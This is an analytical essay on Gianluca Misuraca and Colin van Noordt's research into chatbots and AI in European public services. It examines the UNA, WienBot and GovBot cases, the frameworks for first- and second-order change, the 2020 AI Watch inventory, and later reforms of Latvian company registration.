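# Gianluca Misuraca's work on chatbots and AI in government services

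## What it means for technology to change a public service

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation with people in ordinary language, typed or spoken. By 2018 several European public offices had put one online to answer citizens' questions. In *New Wine in Old Bottles*, Van Noordt and Misuraca (2019) examined what organisational changes follow when a public service introduces a chatbot. Using published documents on three well-known cases (UNA in Latvia, WienBot in Vienna and GovBot in Bonn), they found only minor changes. The chatbots told people about services, and people then went through much the same procedures as before.

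Colin van Noordt, the first author, was studying for a joint master's degree from the universities of Leuven, Münster and Tallinn, and wrote the paper as a visiting researcher at the Seville site of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. Gianluca Misuraca was a senior scientist there. They published the paper in the proceedings of ePart 2019, a conference on electronic participation held in San Benedetto del Tronto that September, though citations often list it under EGOV, a conference on e-government. It is on pages 49 to 59 of volume 11686 in Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science, and Misuraca was one of the volume's editors.

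### The promise of e-government

E-government is the use of information technology, above all the internet, to run government and deliver its services. In the 1990s its advocates expected it to do much more than reduce waiting times. Van Noordt and Misuraca summarise the stages they expected. Public bodies would begin with information provision, which means telling people about a service, its rules and where to apply. They would then add two-way communication with citizens, and after that transactions, in which a person completes a service or an official step in it, such as filing an application or paying a fee. The last stage was the integrated service, which joins the steps of several public bodies so that the citizen need not go to each. Integration matters most at a "life event", an occasion that requires dealings with several public bodies. For example, someone starting a business has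 to register it, obtain licences and permits and pay taxes, and no single office handles all of that.

Most governments got no further than putting information online. Kraemer and King (2003), in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, report that about four-fifths of American city and county governments had a website by then, but about two percent let people pay a tax, a parking ticket or a permit fee online. Where online services did exist, citizens often didn't use them. Savoldelli, Codagnone and Misuraca (2014), in *Understanding the eGovernment paradox*, reviewed literature from 1994 to 2013 and found adoption still low after two decades of public investment. They argue that for much of that time, the people deploying e-government had concentrated on technical and operational matters. In a 2012 forerunner, *Explaining the eGovernment paradox*, they traced the problem in most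 mature governments to weak policy evaluation and weak engagement of stakeholders. Misuraca had therefore been studying this problem for years before he co-wrote the chatbot paper.

Many offices may have gone no further than publishing information because that was the easiest step, an explanation van Noordt and Misuraca take from a 2013 article by Norris and Reddick on American local government. An office can publish its rules and opening hours without changing what it does, whereas an online transaction takes far more money and effort.

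Kraemer and King, who had studied computers in government and business for some thirty-five years, offer a less forgiving explanation. In the 2006 journal article that the chatbot paper cites, they challenge the "reform hypothesis", the idea that information technology changes the form of an administration and not just its efficiency. In the studies they review, organisations mostly used computers to strengthen the arrangement they already had, because the people who decide what to buy sit at the top of that arrangement and seldom buy equipment to dismantle it. In American cities, computing strengthened whoever already held power, whether a professional city manager or a strong elected mayor. Middle managers who controlled decisions about computing tended to use it to increase their own numbers, while top managers tended to use it to reduce them.

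One of their cases is directly relevant to integrated services. In the 1970s the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, along with many state and local governments, backed computer systems for sharing information about clients, needs and resources among the public and private agencies serving a large city. They hoped that shared data would get the agencies to work together where earlier administrative reforms had failed. The local agencies saw no benefit to themselves, and the systems ended along with the reform.

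Computers can still change some things. Kraemer and King describe how automated accounting made reluctant finance directors reveal long-standing practices that fell short of professional standards, and how it gave elected officials more control over money. But reform was already expected there, and the technology served it. Kraemer and King concede that their evidence is mostly American and that much of it predates the web. In reply, they cite the political scientist Jane Fountain, who studied the internet in US federal agencies. She had expected it to overwhelm the old organisational forms, but concluded that it left the deep structure of political relationships intact.

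Kraemer and King also question whether government needs this kind of reform at all. Bureaucracies do complicated work reliably for decades, and reformers, they complain, never say what is broken. Van Noordt and Misuraca assume, rather than show, that citizens would be better off with fewer procedures and with offices that work together. That seems right to me as a general matter of convenience, but an office that installed a chatbot to cut down on phone calls has not failed if it gets fewer calls.

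European researchers had reached similar conclusions about the promises. In *The myths of e-government*, Bekkers and Homburg (2007) found the same myths in all the national policies they examined, including that technological change is inevitable and that it brings a new and better government. They concluded that existing empirical studies gave these myths little support. Van Noordt and Misuraca also cite Norris (2010) to support the point that the expected reforms had not arrived.

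A government can redesign its procedures first and then bring in technology to serve the new design. Weerakkody, Janssen and El-Haddadeh (2021), in *The resurgence of business process re-engineering in public sector transformation efforts*, studied two local authorities that tried this, one English and one Dutch, both with a reputation for innovation. Efficiency improved and some processes were joined up across departments, but silos persisted in reshaped or new forms. The English authority's chief information officer recalled managers who favoured quick fixes to avoid substantial change. The study drew on only nine interviews, but integration was only partial even in these two favourable cases.

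Chatbots revived old hopes for technology in public services. Van Noordt and Misuraca quote a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2020 the average person would have more conversations with chatbots than with their spouse. Other enthusiasts expected chatbots to relieve staff of repetitive questions, carry out transactions and even create new ways to make decisions with citizens.

### First-order and second-order change

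To judge such hopes one needs a measure of change, and van Noordt and Misuraca built theirs from two earlier frameworks. Misuraca and Viscusi (2015), in *Shaping public sector innovation theory*, distinguish four kinds of change that technology can produce in government:

- Incremental change: an office automates routine tasks and becomes more efficient.
- Organisational change: technology supports or complements existing efforts to improve how the organisation works.
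- Disruptive change: technology creates a new mechanism for delivering services or making policy.
- Radical change: people make substantial use of technology outside the recognised institutions, and so change the system of government or transform how it makes policy. The example given is the mobilising of protests.

Misuraca and Viscusi describe incremental and organisational change as gradual adaptation. They use "second order" only for changes "likely to modify substantially the way governance and policy-making is exercised", and call the more common improvements to internal processes "first order". Both terms predate e-government. The reference entry *Second-Order Change* traces them to a 1974 book by members of the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, who worked on communication and psychiatry.

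Nograšek and Vintar (2014), in *E-government and organisational transformation of government*, sort changes by depth, meaning the level of the organisation they reach. Vrbek and Jukić (2023), in *Covid-19 as the litmus test of public organisation resilience in turbulent times*, reproduce the scheme. First-order change happens at the workplace, where staff automate activities, drop unnecessary ones or pass them to someone else. Second-order change happens across the whole organisation and includes new leadership styles, new lines of authority and the integration of processes across departments.

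The two frameworks can classify the same event differently. Suppose an agency moves authority from its branches to its head office to support a new computer system. For Nograšek and Vintar, that is second-order change because it reaches the whole organisation. For Misuraca and Viscusi, it could still be organisational change, which falls on the gradual side of their division. Van Noordt and Misuraca classify change by size. They use "first-order change" for the automation of existing tasks, with at most small internal adjustments, and "second-order change" for changes in how a service is delivered, or in how policy is made and government organised.

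They list all four magnitudes in their background section but draw their conclusion with just these two categories. That makes the verdict easy to state and rather coarse. A chatbot that issued permits would land in the same category as an uprising organised over social media. At the other end, an office that merely automated its replies counts the same as one that also rearranged its staff. (Their 2020 inventory of government AI systems uses four classes.)

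The order of a change is also distinct from how far a service has moved from information through transactions to integration. Misuraca and Gagliardi's *ICT-Enabled Social Innovation (IESI)* plots a similar pair of scales on separate axes, one for the kind of innovation and the other for the degree of integration between service providers. The two often rise together, but not always. An office can accept applications online but have a clerk print and process each one as before, so citizens get an online transaction while the office's work hardly changes. Misuraca and Viscusi's example of disruptive change is giving everyone direct access to the same information through websites, which only provides information. By that example, a chatbot's lack of transactions does not by itself show that it changed little.

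### A parking permit, level by level

An invented example shows how the two scales relate. A city requires residents to have a permit to park on their street. To get one, a resident brings proof of address and the car's registration papers to the parking office, fills in a form and pays a fee. A clerk then checks the papers and prints the permit.

A city installs a chatbot that tells residents which papers to bring, what a permit costs and when the office opens. This is information provision, and the change is incremental because the chatbot gives answers that a clerk used to give over the phone, and residents still have to go to the office.

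After some months, fewer people call. The office moves two clerks from the phones to disputed applications and asks a third to keep the chatbot's answers up to date. These new duties are also a small organisational change, but still a first-order one. The resident still gets only information from the chatbot and may notice no difference.

Next the city lets the resident do everything in the conversation. She proves her identity electronically and pays, the program checks her address and her car against the official records, and the permit arrives on her phone. The service has become a transaction. The change is disruptive in Misuraca and Viscusi's sense, and second-order, because the city now delivers the permit by a new mechanism. If the chatbot had only collected her details and emailed a form to the clerk, she would have completed one official step, the filing, but the procedure behind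 it would not have changed.

Finally, the city abolishes the application. When a resident reports a new address, the population and vehicle registers send it to the parking office, which issues the permit automatically. Moving house is a life event, and several public bodies have combined their steps into an integrated service for it. This change is again second-order, and the chatbot has no part in it because residents have nothing left to ask. Dropping a step can be a much smaller change. If the parking office merely stopped asking for a second copy of the form, Nograšek and Vintar would count that as first-order, because it removes an unnecessary activity at the workplace.

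Even abolishing the application falls short of radical change. That would require something like residents allocating the parking spaces among themselves through their own app, until the city lost control of parking or had to remake its policy.

### How a chatbot of 2018 found its answers

The first chatbot dates from 1966. In van Noordt and Misuraca's description, a basic chatbot matches the user's input against patterns and replies with what it finds in a store of knowledge. Someone at the office had to fill that store by listing the questions citizens commonly ask and writing an answer to each.

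The harder part was recognising a question however a citizen worded it. Ganseman and Vanhalst (2018), in *Conversational Interfaces & Chatbots*, explain that a chatbot learns from example sentences and gives better answers when it has more of them. In the parking office, staff might enter "What does a permit cost?", "How much is resident parking?" and dozens of other variants. The program would then match a new message to the set of examples it most resembled and return the answer stored for that set. Collecting the examples took work. *Government-wide chatbot in the making*, published by Ziptone, describes how developers of a chatbot shared by several Dutch municipalities drew on call scripts and live chat sessions, content editors from Utrecht and Tilburg joined the team, and the training used thousands of sentences.

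Such a program could cope with unexpected wording, but it could only give answers that someone had already written. If the parking office had stored nothing about the vehicle register, a resident who asked about it got no useful reply. However well the matching worked, the program could only return text. For the chatbot to issue a permit, the city would also have to connect it to the city's records and payment system, establish who was asking, and decide that a permit could go out without a clerk's approval.

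## The three chatbots and the argument drawn from them

An office can reorganise its work around a chatbot even if the chatbot only returns stored text. To find out whether offices did so, van Noordt and Misuraca ran a multiple case study, looking for the same pattern in several cases so that the result would not depend on the peculiarities of one. They chose UNA, WienBot and GovBot as award-winning examples that might indicate where chatbots in the European public sector were heading.

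They did only desk research, without interviews, and most of the published documents they used came from people with a reason to praise the chatbots. The paper's references for UNA include the Latvian Ministry of Justice, the company that built the chatbot and the organiser of an award it won. For WienBot, they are city publications and an award page. Those for GovBot are mostly pages by the city of Bonn and a software company that sells GovBot.

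### What each chatbot did in 2019

UNA was the chatbot of Latvia's Register of Enterprises, which records companies, associations and other legal entities. In 2017 the Register's staff answered more than 67,500 phone calls, many of them about the same few matters. The Register described the project in *UNA* (2018), an entry in the OECD's collection of public-sector innovations. A core team of five worked with the Latvian company Tilde for seven months and launched the chatbot on 13 June 2018, on the Register's website and on Facebook Messenger. It started with 400 answers to 15,000 questions. People could ask how to register or close a company, and applicants could ask about the status of their documents. To register a company, they still had to fill in, sign and send the documents and pay the fee outside the chat.

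Van Noordt and Misuraca report that 44% of the questions put to UNA were general and that the chatbot dealt with them easily. In the OECD entry, the 44% is part of a breakdown of questions by topic, with 33% on registration, 8% on liquidation, 3% on the progress of documents and 12% on other topics, which adds up to 100%. The 44% is therefore not a success rate, and it doesn't measure how many answers were right or how many people phoned the Register anyway.

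The city of Vienna developed WienBot itself and launched it in 2017, covering about 350 topics. The city had noticed thousands of searches a month on its website and wanted to give smartphone users a short answer instead of a page to read. Parking was an especially popular subject. The chatbot worked in German and could reply in Viennese dialect. It gave a link when a request needed more than an answer, so someone who reported a lost umbrella, for example, got the pages of the lost property office.

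GovBot in Bonn was still in a test phase. Two software companies, publicplan and Materna, had developed it for German public administration, and the city of Krefeld and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia used the same technology. Residents of Bonn could ask it for opening hours and application forms. It could also help them fill in a form, such as one for a licence plate, and book the appointment they would bring it to.

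### Where information ends and a transaction begins

Status checks, form-filling and appointments are hard to place on the scale from information to transaction. One way to place them is to ask what the office has after the conversation that it didn't have before.

A status check is information provision, not a transaction, because it gives the office nothing new and leaves the application where it was. The applicant learns something about her own case, which is more useful than a general answer and may require a connection to the office's records. Help with a form is also not a transaction if the person takes the completed form to the office herself.

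Booking is different because it adds an entry to the office's calendar, and in Bonn the resident had to make an appointment anyway. By the definition used here, GovBot therefore completed a small transaction. Van Noordt and Misuraca partly concede this when they write that no transactions seemed possible apart from scheduling an appointment. The exception only slightly weakens their argument, because the resident still went to the office and the clerk still handled the licence plate as before.

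### The argument

Set out in steps, the paper's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The chatbots tell people about services but do not complete them.
2. Each chatbot draws only on the knowledge of the organisation that runs it.
3. Staff have more time for complex cases, but they follow the same procedures as before.
4. So the documents show only first-order change.

Van Noordt and Misuraca predict that if other offices copy these examples, a citizen who now has to look through ten government websites will have to talk to ten chatbots instead, since none will have the others' information. Unless the offices share data, she will also have to give each chatbot the same details.

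They argue that replacing the administrative procedures was harder than providing the technology. Most countries, they point out, already had some form of electronic identification for citizens, and electronic signatures and online payment could handle the remaining steps. They advise asking whether a procedure could be simplified or eliminated before using a chatbot to explain it.

### Testing the steps

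The evidence for the first premise is good, partly because the sources were promotional. A ministry or software company advertising a chatbot would almost certainly have mentioned it if the chatbot registered companies. But van Noordt and Misuraca also write that chatbot users then had to go through the traditional procedures, which was only partly true in Latvia. According to the Register's annual report for 2023, *Publiskais gada pārskats*, its online registration service dated from 2012, so a founder could leave the chat and apply on another government site. Vienna's website also offered many online services, as the paper mentions. A link to a working online form may serve a citizen as well as a form inside the chat, so judging how far a service has moved towards transactions requires looking at the whole service and not just the chatbot.

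The second premise fits UNA best, because UNA could not answer questions about the other steps of starting a business, such as permits and taxes. WienBot is a weaker example because a city government contains many offices, and having 350 topics in one place already spared residents some of the searching that van Noordt and Misuraca had in mind.

Desk research is least suited to the third premise, because offices announce new services to the public but seldom publish changes in who does what. Van Noordt and Misuraca concede that there may have been changes nobody mentioned online, and they invite others to do the interviews. In an entry for the OECD that they cite, the Register announced a new profession, the "chat bot trainer", for employees who taught UNA new answers. The paper's statement that the nature of civil servants' work doesn't seem to change "at all" is therefore too strong, although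 a new duty for a few employees is still a first-order change.

The study also could not establish what effects the chatbots had. When the paper came out, UNA had been running for about a year and GovBot was still in testing, but a reorganisation can take several years. Van Noordt and Misuraca had no figures for calls, visits or processing times before and after the launch. Such figures remained scarce in Latvia. For *Mākslīgā intelekta ieviešana un izmantošana Latvijā* (2025), the State Audit Office surveyed public bodies about their use of AI. Of the 17 that used it, seven reported higher productivity and eight had not yet checked. The auditors found no central record of whether AI had made the administration more efficient.

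Prize-winning cases may not be typical, and this can distort the result in either direction. If even the most admired chatbots did not change procedures, ordinary ones probably didn't either, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion. But juries may reward novelty and charm, and so could overlook a dull program connected to an office's records. The South African Policy Innovation Lab's catalogue of government AI tools, drawn from European Union data, includes a pilot by the Irish tax authority. Its voice assistant answered callers' questions about tax clearance certificates and in some cases processed the applications. We cannot estimate how common such systems were from three famous cases.

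A better information service may also be useful in itself. Tilde's *The first AI-chatbot of public administration in Latvia* (2021) reports that explanations and definitions were the most popular subject in conversations with virtual assistants, although people rarely asked call-centre staff for them. Students used UNA for homework. Tilde had a product to sell, but this finding does not obviously help its case, since answering questions that nobody would have asked by phone does not reduce the call centre's work. People did get answers they would otherwise have gone without, and researchers who look only for changes in procedure will count that as almost nothing.

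A modest version of the paper's conclusion holds. In 2019 the public documents showed no second-order change at these three offices. They were enough to rule out the most visible kind, a chatbot that carried out the service, but not internal changes at the offices.

### WienBot and GovBot since 2019

The City of Vienna's WienBot is still an information service, but it has improved. As of August 2026, its page lists sample questions about where to get a passport, whether a dog has to be registered and when the next bus arrives. It draws its answers from the city's open data, its events database and a live connection to the public transport operator. That connection goes beyond the city's own web pages, so the second premise now fits WienBot even less well. People can also use it in English and Ukrainian through machine translation, and they can reach it through the messaging service Signal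 as well as on the web and in apps.

The page lists no transactions. When asked about AI in its administration, the City of Vienna said WienBot was the only AI application that citizens come into contact with. More than eight years after the launch, the city had expanded the chatbot's knowledge and audience but still presented it as a place to get answers.

Less evidence is available for Bonn. According to a November 2023 entry in the Policy Innovation Lab catalogue, the city's chatbot, also known as Botty Bonn, had been moved to a new technical basis, and the city planned to add information on all municipal services and bring its earlier "expert bots" into the same system. Bonn evidently had several chatbots by then and had decided to combine them. The entry marks the project as implemented but describes most of this work as planned, so it doesn't establish how much Bonn carried out or whether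 the chatbot was still running in 2026. It mentions no transactions beyond those of 2019.

### UNA and the reform of company registration

UNA grew for three years. By 2021, Tilde reports, it had served more than 25,000 customers, sent 234,483 messages, expanded from 3 topics to 60, and added English. Up to 13% of the Register's customers chose it over the other channels. Some employees had retrained as bot trainers, and call-centre staff used UNA's stored answers to advise people by phone. These figures come from the vendor and don't show how often UNA solved a problem.

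In 2018 the Register thought that virtual assistants would probably be able to register new companies one day. Three years later its plans had shrunk to considering adding UNA to the online services as a first level of support.

In the summer of 2023 the Register switched UNA off on its website. Changes to the commercial law took effect on 1 June and 1 July, and customers also needed help with a new online portal. The 2023 report explains that the Register moved the customer advisers who trained UNA to the telephones. Time spent on calls rose from an average of 200 hours a month in 2022 to 300 in 2023. The chatbot was meant to take routine questions off the staff, but the Register saved staff time during its busiest period by switching it off. A change in the law makes stored answers wrong, and staff have to rewrite them at the same time as more customers are calling.

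The Register had planned to move UNA to the new portal that year but dropped the plan after concluding that people filling in an application need different help from people reading a website. It promised to review the role of AI. The next two annual reports, *2024 gada pārskats* and *2025 gada pārskats*, describe customer support by telephone and do not mention UNA.

While UNA was off the website, company registration changed a good deal. The new portal, which fully replaced the old online service in July 2023, let customers sign and pay in the same place, but they still had to attach a separate application form, and some complained. In spring 2025 the Register introduced a version without that step. According to the Ministry of Justice, the founder logs in and enters her details, and the system produces the application, the decision to establish the company, the articles of association and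 the entry in the register of shareholders. She then checks and signs the documents and pays the state fee.

The service is for the simplest case, in which one person is the founder, the sole board member and the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the company). That case is common. Nearly 80% of the companies registered in 2024 were small-capital companies or had a single founder, though not all of those would qualify. The head of the Register told the ministry that preparing the documents now takes up to five minutes, while the Register's 2025 report gives a figure of about fifteen minutes for preparing and submitting them. Neither figure includes the wait for a decision. A satisfied customer quoted in the report had a company in three days. The Register said in its 2024 report that it wanted to move gradually towards automated checks and an immediate decision,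 but in 2025 its state notaries still carried out registration.

Parliament also removed some of the paperwork. Since February 2025 banks have had the right to obtain information on beneficial owners from the Register, so a founder no longer has to give the same documents to both the bank and the Register. Since summer 2025 a company with up to €50,000 of share capital paid in cash no longer needs a bank's certificate to prove the payment. Since January 2026 a company that is closing down no longer has to send the Register its final accounts if the tax authority already has them. These changes are very close to what van Noordt and Misuraca had recommended. The head of the Register, Laima Letiņa, similarly said after a 2025 government workshop on cutting bureaucracy that improvement could also mean using plainer language and dropping old processes that were of little use even in digital form.

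The new registration is a second-order change by the paper's standard, because the state delivers the service in a new way, but the chatbot seems to have contributed little to it. The 2023 report traces the portal's design to customer surveys from 2017 and 2019, complaints, European rules and the need to replace computer systems from the 1990s. Conversations with UNA might have shown the designers where founders got stuck, but the report attributes this to phone calls, during which an adviser can connect to the customer's session, see where she goes wrong and tell the developers.

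Some evidence points the other way. *Virtuālais asistents "UNA"*, in a list of innovations kept by Latvia's State Chancellery, credits the chatbot with encouraging change inside the Register and across the administration, and UNA may have accustomed staff and customers to dealing with each other online. But the Register began moving to remote service in 2017, before UNA existed, and introduced the new registration about two years after switching UNA off. The number of calls answered also fell, from 54,733 in 2024 to 48,661 in 2025. The simpler procedure may have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from other causes.

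### Ten chatbots or one

The prediction about ten unconnected chatbots has proved half right in Latvia. Several public bodies, including the revenue service and the court administration, acquired assistants with their own names, but the government also built a shared one, Zintis. When Zintis went live on the State Chancellery's website in January 2022, the Chancellery counted 45 institutions with the shared chatbot (Valsts kanceleja, 2022). It later put the number at 55. The OECD's *AI virtual assistant/chatbot network* (2025), an entry supplied by the Latvian government, gives the same number and lists the network as active, though it does not separate the chatbot from a shared system for managing websites.

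Each institution trains Zintis to answer its own visitors' common questions. Zintis also has a central knowledge base for people who ask the wrong institution and for questions that concern several institutions. The Chancellery admits that this knowledge base is incomplete and grows gradually. It still addresses the problem that van Noordt and Misuraca described, at least for information, though citizens still have to apply to the responsible institution themselves.

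Latvia has since tried to bring the applications together for businesses as well. On 19 February 2026 the Investment and Development Agency of Latvia opened a new version of its portal, which it describes in *Business.gov.lv kļūst par uzņēmēju vienoto digitālo kontaktpunktu*. The portal covers more than 600 state online services, support programmes, licences and requirements, arranged by "life situation", such as starting a company or making changes to one. Users can move between the services of the agency, the tax authority, the Register and other bodies with a single login.

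This is the life-event approach that UNA lacked. It comes close to an integrated service, but users still have to use each office's service separately, even though they no longer have to find each office. The agency plans to add more public services by 2030. Planned additions also include AI tools that would tailor the information to each user.

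## The 2020 inventory of government AI systems

A year after their chatbot paper, Misuraca and van Noordt published a study with a much larger sample. *Artificial Intelligence in public services* (2020) collected 230 uses of AI by public bodies in the 27 EU countries, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and rated each by how much it changed the administration. The study was for AI Watch, which the European Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor AI in Europe. Misuraca led AI Watch's work on the public sector. Interoperable Europe, the Commission's portal for digital government, lists a "side paper" on the transformative impact of chatbots next to the inventory.

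### From 400 initiatives to 230

Between May 2019 and February 2020, Misuraca and van Noordt searched national policy documents, consultancy reports and public websites, and governments sent them further cases. The list grew to about 400 initiatives. They removed many pure research projects with no prospective use in a public service, and any system if they couldn't tell whether an office had ever used it or still did. That left 230 initiatives, some of which were still pilots.

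The report on the 2020 inventory calls it "by no means a representative sample". The inventory could easily miss projects whose documents were not in English, or that offices described as data science rather than AI. These gaps distorted the country totals. The inventory lists 18 systems for Portugal and five for Germany. Arias Sierra's *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration* counts 74 for Portugal and 220 for Germany in the Commission's successor database as of March 2026. Some of that increase is real growth, but Germany is very unlikely to have been so far behind Portugal in 2020.

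The percentages below therefore describe these 230 systems, not European government as a whole. Comparisons within the sample are also risky, because anyone with a web browser can find even a simple public chatbot, while a simple program that sorts an office's internal mail seldom gets any publicity. If the search found simple chatbots more easily than other simple software, chatbots will look more modest compared with the other systems than they were.

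### The four classes

Misuraca and van Noordt adapted their classes from the scheme that Misuraca and Viscusi had published in 2015:

- Incremental or technical change: the office adds AI without a clear follow-up in how it works. Their examples are predictions that nobody acts on and chatbots "with limited functionalities".
- Organisational or sustained change: AI alters existing practices or the tasks of staff, for instance when software handles large numbers of requests and employees have time for other work.
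- Transformative or disruptive change: the office delivers a service in a new way that would be impossible without AI. Examples are social protection that reaches people before they apply, and chatbots "with advanced functionalities".
- Radical change: AI enables large-scale reform of policy, of governance or of the relations between organisations.

The last class is broader than its 2015 counterpart. The 2015 class was about people using technology outside the recognised institutions, whereas a government could also reach the 2020 class by reforming itself.

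The inventory also divides the systems into ten types of technology. The largest type, with 52 systems, combines chatbots and other digital assistants with recommendation systems, which suggest options to a user based on past behaviour. Below, "chatbots" refers to this whole type. The inventory's tables don't show how many of the 52 hold a conversation.

| Class of change | Chatbots | Other systems | All systems |
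|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental or technical | 34 (65%) | 93 (52%) | 127 |
| Organisational or sustained | 8 (15%) | 50 (28%) | 58 |
| Transformative or disruptive | 9 (17%) | 33 (19%) | 42 |
| Radical | 1 (2%) | 2 (1%) | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 178 | 230 |

### Were chatbots unusually conservative?

Chatbots look conservative if only the lowest class, "incremental", is considered, since it contains 65% of them and 52% of the other systems. But this gap would have vanished if just seven of the chatbots had been put one class higher.

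Much of it also comes from two other types of technology. Only 2 of the 16 systems for robotics and process automation are incremental, and only 11 of the 29 systems that make or support decisions by fixed rules are. Among the remaining 133 systems, 60% are incremental. The incremental share for chatbots is thus close to that for most of the other software in the inventory, such as image recognition and predictive tools.

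The 2019 paper defined first-order change more broadly, including small organisational adjustments as well as automation, so the nearest equivalent is the first two classes combined. These contain 42 of the 52 chatbots (81%) and 143 of the other 178 systems (80%), so chatbots are not unusual by this measure.

The match with the 2019 paper is only approximate because the organisational class has no upper limit on the size of the change. It could include an office that gave two clerks new duties as well as one that rebuilt a whole department, and the 2019 paper would have treated the rebuilding as second-order change. Depending on how many cases of that kind there are, the share of first-order change is between 65% and 81% for chatbots and between 52% and 80% for the other systems.

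The ratings are consistent with van Noordt and Misuraca's 2019 paper, which found that most chatbots brought little change, but they give little reason to think that chatbots brought less change than other AI. This fits the paper's explanation that the difficulty lay in replacing administrative procedures, not in the chatbot itself.

Misuraca and van Noordt rated ten of the 52 chatbots transformative or radical, whereas the earlier paper found no second-order change in its three cases. The two results are compatible, because three chatbots drawn at random from the 52 would include none of the ten about half the time. The earlier finding was reasonable for those three cases, but a reader who took them as typical of every government chatbot would have overlooked perhaps a fifth of this group.

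The discussion of the classes doesn't name the ten systems, so it isn't clear what they did. Based on the country totals, the radical one was in Belgium, Estonia or Finland, since each has one of the three radical systems. The totals don't narrow down where the other nine were.

### What the ratings measure

The ratings are partly circular because the definitions mention chatbots by name and sort them by what they can do. A chatbot that only answers common questions is incremental by definition. The finding that 34 of 52 chatbots brought incremental change therefore partly restates the fact that many chatbots had few functions. Finding out whether limited chatbots leave an office unchanged would require studying the offices that use them.

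The same problem affects the other side of the comparison. The definition of organisational change gives robotic process automation as its example, and half of the systems in the robotics and automation type fell into that class. The example of predictions without action is better, because it at least refers to something the office did or failed to do.

The definitions can conflict, as they do for UNA. Its limited functions make it incremental, but according to the same authors it also gave employees more time for complex cases, which is close to their example of organisational change. They don't state in their case study of UNA which class they chose.

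The same report describes a Polish system whose effect differed greatly from its design. The labour ministry introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help they could get. The ministry intended the program to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. But clerks questioned fewer than one in a hundred of its decisions, because they lacked time, feared their supervisors or assumed that the process was objective. Anyone rating the system by its design would have classed it as a tool that assisted clerks, although it had in effect taken over their decision. The Constitutional Tribunal later ruled the profiling unconstitutional, and the government dismantled it in June 2019.

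Misuraca and van Noordt call the ratings estimates of "innovation potential" and write that it is often unclear what changes or reforms followed from the use of AI. But they also write that more than half of the systems "bring only incremental or technical changes", which is a statement about results. The first description is better because the inventory contains informed guesses, made mostly from documents, about what each system might change.

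A test without the circularity would record what each chatbot can do and, separately, which steps citizens still had to take after the launch, who made the decisions and what the office staff did. One could then check whether chatbots with more functions led to more change at the office. Doing this for 52 systems in many countries and languages would be a large project, and the authors asked for more case studies.

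### UNA and Trelleborg

Misuraca and van Noordt described eight systems in more detail, including UNA. Much of the text comes almost word for word from the 2019 paper. It again includes the awards, the relief for staff and the 44% figure, which is not a success rate.

The 2020 version leaves out the criticism that founders still had to follow the traditional process and that UNA didn't cover the steps at other offices. It ends with the staff having more time for complex tasks, and it lists a lower administrative burden and a better experience for citizens as UNA's "(expected) impact". It also omits the main point of the earlier account, that UNA could not register a company.

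The study was about how AI changes public services, yet it dropped the one passage about UNA that addressed this question, probably because the authors shortened an old text to fit a two-paragraph profile. They are unlikely to have changed their minds, since they repeat the 2019 argument in general terms in their literature review, writing that innovations with information technology usually change only the processes that are easy to adjust. They are also unlikely to have wanted to spare governments, since they include the Polish system and SyRI, a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud that a court stopped in early 2020.

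Trelleborg, a municipality in Sweden, received more than 300 applications for social benefits a month. Applicants waited eight days on average for a decision, and sometimes as long as twenty. While they waited, they contacted the office to ask about their applications, which made more work for the staff. A chatbot could have answered these enquiries, but Trelleborg tried to eliminate the wait that prompted them.

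It did so in two steps. In 2015 it let people apply online, and about 75% eventually did. In 2016 it began using robotic process automation, software that carries out a clerk's routine steps, to process the applications and decide on several benefits. The software needed the data from the online forms. According to Misuraca and van Noordt, all decisions on financial assistance then came within 24 hours. Two employees moved to other work, including complex cases, and caseworkers still handled rejected applications themselves.

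Trelleborg changed the procedure before trying to explain it better, which is the order the 2019 paper recommended. This didn't require advanced AI. The program fills in fields and applies rules, which is much simpler than recognising a question in Latvian, but Trelleborg gave it the authority to make decisions.

Misuraca and van Noordt's evidence is limited to case reports and an early study of staff attitudes, and they don't separate the effect of the online form from that of the automation. Much of the municipality still worked on paper. Some social workers feared for their jobs or disliked handing sensitive decisions to a computer, and some employees resigned when other Swedish municipalities tried to copy the model. Observers worried that a fully automated process would overlook the needs of vulnerable applicants.

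Trelleborg also shows a weakness in the classes. Residents get a decision from software in a day, rather than from a caseworker in a week or more. That looks like a change in how the service is delivered, which would make it second-order change. But the authors use software that handles many requests and gives staff time for other work as an example of organisational change, which counts as first-order when the two lower classes are merged. They don't give Trelleborg's rating either.

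### Three related papers

Misuraca and van Noordt also published shorter papers on the subject. *The use of AI in public services* (2020) presents preliminary results of the same mapping, so its chatbots are not an independent sample.

*Exploratory Insights on Artificial Intelligence for Government in Europe* (online in 2020, in print in 2022) compares three cases of adoption. The conditions that helped offices use AI were much like those that earlier research had found for other government technology. This partly supports the 2019 paper's decision to judge chatbots by the history of e-government.

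Their 2022 article in *Government Information Quarterly* sorts 250 European AI cases by the government function they serve. Most support public service delivery, fewer support internal management, and very few support policymaking. Chatbots that answer the public belong in the first group. The classification shows where chatbots are used, but not how much, if at all, they change the service.

### Counting chatbots after 2020

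Chatbots made up 23% of the 2020 inventory. None of the Commission's later figures can be compared with that number, because the categories changed.

In *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector*, Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection to 686 cases by December 2021. They replaced the ten types of technology with a general list of AI fields and dropped the four classes of change. They reported that 24% of cases use natural language processing, which means techniques for handling written or spoken language. This category also covers translation and automatic document processing, and a case could have several labels, so the 24% can't be compared directly with the similar-looking share of chatbots in the earlier inventory.

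Some of the example chatbots gave people personalised information about health or travel, and others sped up the administration's internal processes. Only 38% of all the cases in the inventory were in daily use, while 30% were pilots and 25% were still in development. It was therefore too early to assess whether most of them had changed a service.

The Commission then moved the collection to a new observatory. Brizuela, Montino and colleagues (2024) introduced the observatory in *Public Sector Tech Watch*, with more than a thousand cases of AI and blockchain, a technology for shared records. The Joint Research Centre calls the dataset a work in progress and keeps adding to it. Arias Sierra found that by March 2026 it contained 1,805 AI cases, of which 276 (15%) had "communication" as their main capability. Most of those, 162, were in general public services. This is not a count of chatbots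 either, since a chatbot may be filed under "learning" and a translation program under "communication". The 15% also doesn't show a decline from the 24% reported in 2022, because the earlier figure included every label and the later one only the main label.

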